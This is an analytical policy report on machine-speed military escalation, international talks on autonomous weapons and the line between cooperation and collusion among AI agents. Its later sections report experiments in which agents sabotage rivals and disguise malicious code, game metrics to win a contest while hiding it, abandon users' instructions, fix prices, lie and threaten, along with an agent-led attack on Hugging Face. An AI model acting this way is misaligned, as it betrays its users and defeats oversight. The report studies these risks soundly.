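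None of these experiments tested speed. The models took turns and had as long as they needed for each one, and Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for each turn. The games show that language models can escalate against one another, but the claim that they would do so too fast for people to intervene still depends on the reasoning about reply times.

### What has happened outside simulations?

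There is no well-documented public case of two opposing military AI systems widening a conflict by reacting to each other. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But A News notes that public information does not always show how involved people were in a particular attack, so such a case could have happened without outsiders knowing. That is not a reason to assume one has.

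The closest precedents each lack part of what would drive military escalation at machine speed. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and no opposing system was reacting. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, but the exchange could pause trading for everyone, and no one has that authority over two hostile militaries.

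### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's main talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

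The draft has no wording on escalation or on how opposing systems might interact, so it would not count even as a mention on the four-step scale. Its subject is international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. Commanders apply that law to each attack, asking whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians will be excessive. If two countries' drones attack only each other's warships, every strike could pass these tests while the countries end up in a war that neither wanted.

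One proposed prohibition would ban using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires. A lawyer could argue that this covers some interactions between autonomous systems, because an opposing system makes effects harder to anticipate. But the text refers to effects "in attack", which most naturally means the damage from a strike, not the enemy's response to it.

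Several of the draft's other measures could slow a spiral even though the experts wrote them for a different purpose:

- People should limit how long a weapon operates, where, and how many attacks it makes by itself.
- A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time.
- Countries should test weapons in realistic simulations before using them.

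The first measure would help most. If both sides in the strait had to stop after five automatic replies, the exchange would pause at about 25 drones. The last measure would need only a small addition requiring the simulations to include an opponent whose systems also react automatically. The draft also calls for investigating incidents, but each country would do this internally and would not have to share its findings with the other side.

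The experts changed the draft in September 2026, but none of the changes the chair described concerned escalation. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the chair removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things, and France reminded the meeting that the text was not a treaty. The chair later told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

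Support for going further had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026. In October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations.

The convention's review conference in November produced less. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, which blocked it because the conference decides by consensus. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International.

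The conference instead agreed to two more years of work, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, A News reported. Advocates of rules on interaction therefore have until 2028 to add a sentence about opposing systems to the text. This may be easier if the instrument is voluntary rather than binding, since the major military powers would have less reason to resist the addition.

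Existing humanitarian law binds countries that use autonomous weapons. But rules made specifically for these weapons are lacking, especially rules on how they interact with each other.

### Resolutions, summits and declarations

Broader texts on military AI cover decision support as well as weapons, and some mention escalation. All of them are voluntary.

| Text | Support | Most relevant content |
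|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries, led by the US; not China or Russia | Countries should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries, including the US and China | Responsible use of military AI |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries, including the US but not China | Names miscalculation and escalation as risks; calls for human control over nuclear use |
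| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 votes to 2 | International law applies to military AI; countries should exchange views |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | More than 100 countries; the US and Russia voted against | Human control over nuclear command systems |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending; neither the US nor China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing |

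The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The text from the Seoul summit comes closest to recognising machine-speed escalation. It says AI could contribute to escalation between countries but does not describe two automated systems responding to each other, so it counts as a mention only if read generously.

The political declaration counts as guidance. The ability to switch off a misbehaving system is useful, but neither system in the strait is misbehaving. Each follows its orders using slightly wrong estimates, so an operator watching one of them might see no reason to intervene until late in the exchange.

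The fall in support for the REAIM texts is a reason to doubt that repeated summits will gradually produce rules. The two countries whose systems are most likely to face each other both declined to endorse the latest text.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks, though slowly. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes their first formal meeting on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024. According to people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US restrictions on technology exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as "a trap".

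In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. This is narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A president who decided to launch because an AI system had mistaken a satellite fault for an attack would still meet the commitment. It is also a political statement, not a treaty.

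The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times reports that this changed in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an alert channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. The American version refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the administration's term for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI incidents".

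Neither sentence mentions escalation or opposing systems. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the channel is meant to defuse serious incidents, but that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would tell the other.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the two governments were still developing the channel.

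Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

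Triolo also pointed out that a government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. Both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold. The Hugging Face attack shows how slowly a company can discover what its own agents are doing.

### Which measures could help?

A hotline addresses misread signals. If A's drones attack because of a software fault, A can tell B before B concludes that a war has begun. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one. But B would have to believe the message, and a country planning a surprise attack would have good reason to send the same one. Talking also takes time. If the systems replied to each other every ten seconds, an exchange of 10 drones at the start of a five-minute call would grow to more than 2,000 by the end. The call could help only if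 both systems paused while people talked.

Incident agreements could build in such pauses. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it required no inspections, because each crew could see what the other was doing. A modern version could require autonomous vessels to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance and withdraw after a collision. This would avoid the hardest problem of verification, because neither side would need to read the other's code. Such an agreement would work much less well in cyberspace, where a victim may take weeks to learn who attacked.

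A military can test its system before deployment without an international agreement. It can run the system against copies of itself, other companies' models and deliberately erratic opponents, and check how often a small incident escalates. It will not have the enemy's real system, so good results offer only limited reassurance. A country that learns what makes an opponent's system overreact could also use that knowledge to provoke it. Governments may therefore share their test methods, as Bessent suggested, but keep the results secret.

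Limits on delegation would require a person to approve certain actions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. For conventional weapons, the strongest objection to such limits is that a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a crew that waited for approval could die.

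A limit on automated weapons could let software shoot down a missile aimed at a ship but require a human order to strike the base that launched it. Interception protects the ship without giving the other side a new attack to answer, so the rule would interrupt escalation at the retaliatory strike, where delay does the least harm.

Verification is a harder objection to answer, because a missile looks the same whether or not its software waits for human approval, and a government could remove that step overnight with a software update. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect such a change. A country might also want its rivals to believe that it has given up control. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz that found automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves less room for a leader to back down. The Soviet Dead Hand system relied on similar logic.

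Some limits are worth adopting even if the other side cheats. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a surprise attack can still retaliate hours later, so it loses little by requiring people to confirm a warning first. It also avoids starting a nuclear war because of a mistake by its own software. The case is weaker for countries that fear losing all their weapons in a first strike, and these countries are the most tempted to automate.

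## Can one ask for AI that cooperates and warn against AI that colludes?

Advocates can consistently ask for AI that cooperates and warn against AI that colludes, because collusion is a harmful kind of cooperation. Acting on both requests is harder, because the abilities that help agents cooperate also help them collude. A government that promotes those abilities may get more of both.

### The same strategy, harmless or harmful

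Suppose two repair companies, A and B, use AI agents to decide which jobs to accept in a city. The agents could agree that A will serve only the north and B only the south. The invented payoffs below compare a city where the council sets repair prices with one where the companies set them and charge customers more if only one company will serve them. For simplicity, the companies' profits are the same in both cities.

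| What the agents do | A | B | Customers, if the council sets prices | Customers, if the companies set prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve the whole city | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A keeps to its half | 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Both keep to their halves | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

Dividing the city raises the total payoff from 2 to 6 if the council sets prices, and lowers it from 2 to 0 if the companies do. Someone who looked only at the payoffs of A and B could not tell the two cases apart.

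The agents also need the same abilities in both cases. They have to communicate the boundary, predict whether the other will respect it, and make believable promises. They must be able to punish a breach, because each could earn 4 by cheating while the other complies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on the subject, warns that these abilities are dual-use. For example, an agent that understands others well can also manipulate them. The course adds that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

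### What Anthropic's agents did together

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments with the company's own Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents had the same instructions but separate virtual machines, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

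With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the independent agents, but this comparison overstates the group's advantage because roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Without those, the group found about 5 per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

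Cooperation did change what the agents found, as only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised. OpenAI's agents showed similar skills when they used a message board to organise their attack on Hugging Face. The main difference is that Anthropic had given its agents the forum and the task.

Agents can perform very badly when they have no way to coordinate. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on shared protocols might prevent this.

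Pricing agents colluded when they had a similar opportunity. Anthropic put between three and eight of them in a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs should also end up with identical prices if they compete hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were.

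In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same Python program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested. Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

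With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree to a resolution. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But agents built on the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

A truce between agents was also not always good for their users. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

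Anthropic found a similar problem with trust. In one test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, groups of four agents could make the right decision only if they listened to members who knew something the rest did not. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. Training agents to be more trusting might improve the second result but would probably worsen the first, so agents need to learn when to trust, and likewise when to cooperate.

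These experiments used only Claude models, often several copies of the same one. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour will occur.

### Where could one draw the line?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. The paper examines which methods against human cartels could work on AI agents. It is conceptual and has no experiments of its own.

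Agents that share training data or a similar design can act alike without coordinating, which makes collusion hard to recognise. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. An overseer therefore needs to know how agents would behave if they were acting independently, and for new uses of AI nobody may know this. An overseer that punished every suspicious pattern could also make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should.

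The most natural test is whether cooperation harms anyone outside the group. This works in the repair example, but fair competition also harms outsiders. A reply to the online essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives the example of two friends who improve a business plan and may take customers from other companies without colluding. Anyone applying the test therefore also has to decide which harms are unfair.

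A definition of collusion also has to count people and companies as possible victims. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a common definition, which requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at others' expense. Although the Hugging Face incident left the company worse off, the paper argues that the definition fits the incident poorly, partly because no agents ended up worse off.

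Another test is whether the people the agents represent would consent. This would protect the users whose agents gave up after losing the contest. But most cartels would also pass, since shop owners would usually consent to earning more.

Openness to inspection is easier to check, and a hidden channel is a good reason to investigate. But people also use the word "collusion" for cases with little or no secrecy. Another reply to the essay defines collusion as a secret agreement, which doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, where investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from humans. It also doesn't fit the pricing agents that matched each other on a public board, since they hid nothing.

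The rules of the setting offer a more precise test. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion against the objective that a system's designer intended. A group of agents colludes if its coordinated choices lower the system's score by at least a chosen amount, Δ:

score in normal operation − score with the group's choices ≥ Δ

Suppose agents that arrange hospital transfers normally score 100, but the score drops to 88 when two of them coordinate to favour their own wards. If the threshold for collusion, Δ, is a drop of 10, they have colluded. Nakamura and colleagues gave some agents a private channel in tests of 19 models, and most models tended to collude without being told to. Agents' messages often contained plans to collude that they didn't carry out, so reading only the messages could mislead an overseer.

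This test works best when someone has defined the objective. An open market has no agreed score, and a system's rules can themselves be harmful. Suppose a factory manager orders several agents to delete safety records before an inspection. They discuss the order, all refuse, and tell the manager why. The four tests disagree about this case and about two others:

| Test | Rivals match high prices on a public board | Coding agents settle a dispute by contest | Agents openly refuse to delete safety records |
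|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Collusion | Cooperation, if nobody else is affected | Cooperation |
| Consent of the people represented | Cooperation | Collusion | Collusion |
| Openness to inspection | Cooperation | Unclear, because one agent hid its motive | Cooperation |
| Rules of the setting | Depends on the market's rules | Collusion, if users' instructions count as rules | Depends on whether agents may refuse |

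Harm to outsiders is the best basis for defining collusion because it best matches how most people would judge these cases. Openness and written rules are more practical for everyday enforcement because a marketplace can check them without calculating everyone's losses.

The factory example also suggests a limit on what agents should do together. Each agent can refuse and alert a person without organising the others. If the agents also locked the manager's account, they would be using the methods of the programming conflict for a good cause, and they could use the same methods for a bad one. When an agent only refuses, the manager can give the task to another agent that complies, so it is important that agents also report what they have seen. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that there was no evidence yet that any of OpenAI's agents had tried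 to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face.

### Do official texts address both?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions communication protocols for agents as a possible safeguard and also warns of collusion. But it doesn't define collusion, so it doesn't help companies decide which exchanges a protocol should allow. Singapore's companion report also mentions collusion, but its principle on interacting agents doesn't address it.

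Reid and colleagues do more to reconcile the two aims, although their study is not official guidance. Their proposals let a buyer's and a seller's agents confirm terms with each other, but have the marketplace watch for collusion among sellers. This points to a rule that a seller's agent may discuss price with a buyer's agent, because a sale requires it, but not with a competing seller's agent, because no sale depends on it.

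Idowu and colleagues similarly suggest limiting agents' messages to what the task requires. Agents might still collude just by watching each other's prices, so the researchers also propose giving them only delayed or combined information about competitors. They cite a European case in which container shipping companies had to stop announcing the prices they intended to charge. A regulator could receive detailed logs while competitors saw only delayed averages, so such limits need not conflict with advocates' calls for more transparency.

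Using models from different developers involves a trade-off that is harder to avoid. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. But Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may reason about one another more easily. A mixed group might therefore be worse at both fixing prices and avoiding a collision.

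### Is the tension only a matter of words?

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that the word "collusion" mainly expresses disapproval of particular cooperation. Governments support telephone networks and prosecute people who plan crimes by phone, and few people find this inconsistent. On this view, asking for cooperation and warning against collusion are largely compatible, and advocates of cooperative AI would only have to specify which cooperation they want.

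But the essay also explains why clearer wording won't solve the problem. Developers train agents to work together on large programming tasks. Situations where cooperation is welcome look much like those where it isn't, so it is hard to teach agents to cooperate only when they should.

Training already seems to have had such side effects, making some agents too willing to follow a group and others too ruthless towards competitors. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8.

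The tension also matters to funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* argues for concentrating on skills that reliably benefit society, rather than those that could just as easily be used to deceive or coerce. A shared format for recording deals would probably be a safer investment than a method for influencing how other agents learn. But the foundation acknowledges in its course that it is not yet clear how funders and researchers should apply this principle.

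Governments may do better to change the conditions in which agents operate than to try to limit their abilities. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment with a simulated market of two sellers, run 90 times under each of three sets of conditions. With no rules against collusion, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. But when software monitored the market and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The software did not rewrite the agents' decisions, so they could still cooperate. However, it could see the whole market, which nobody can do on the open web.

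Advocates should therefore avoid presenting "cooperative AI" as a goal in itself. The Paris memo's call for incentives, for example, needs to specify which behaviour to reward. A minister could act on a request for agents that can agree on delivery terms with other companies' agents, and for a ban on competing sellers' agents agreeing on prices. If advocates asked only for agents that cooperate better, a company could count a successful cartel as progress.
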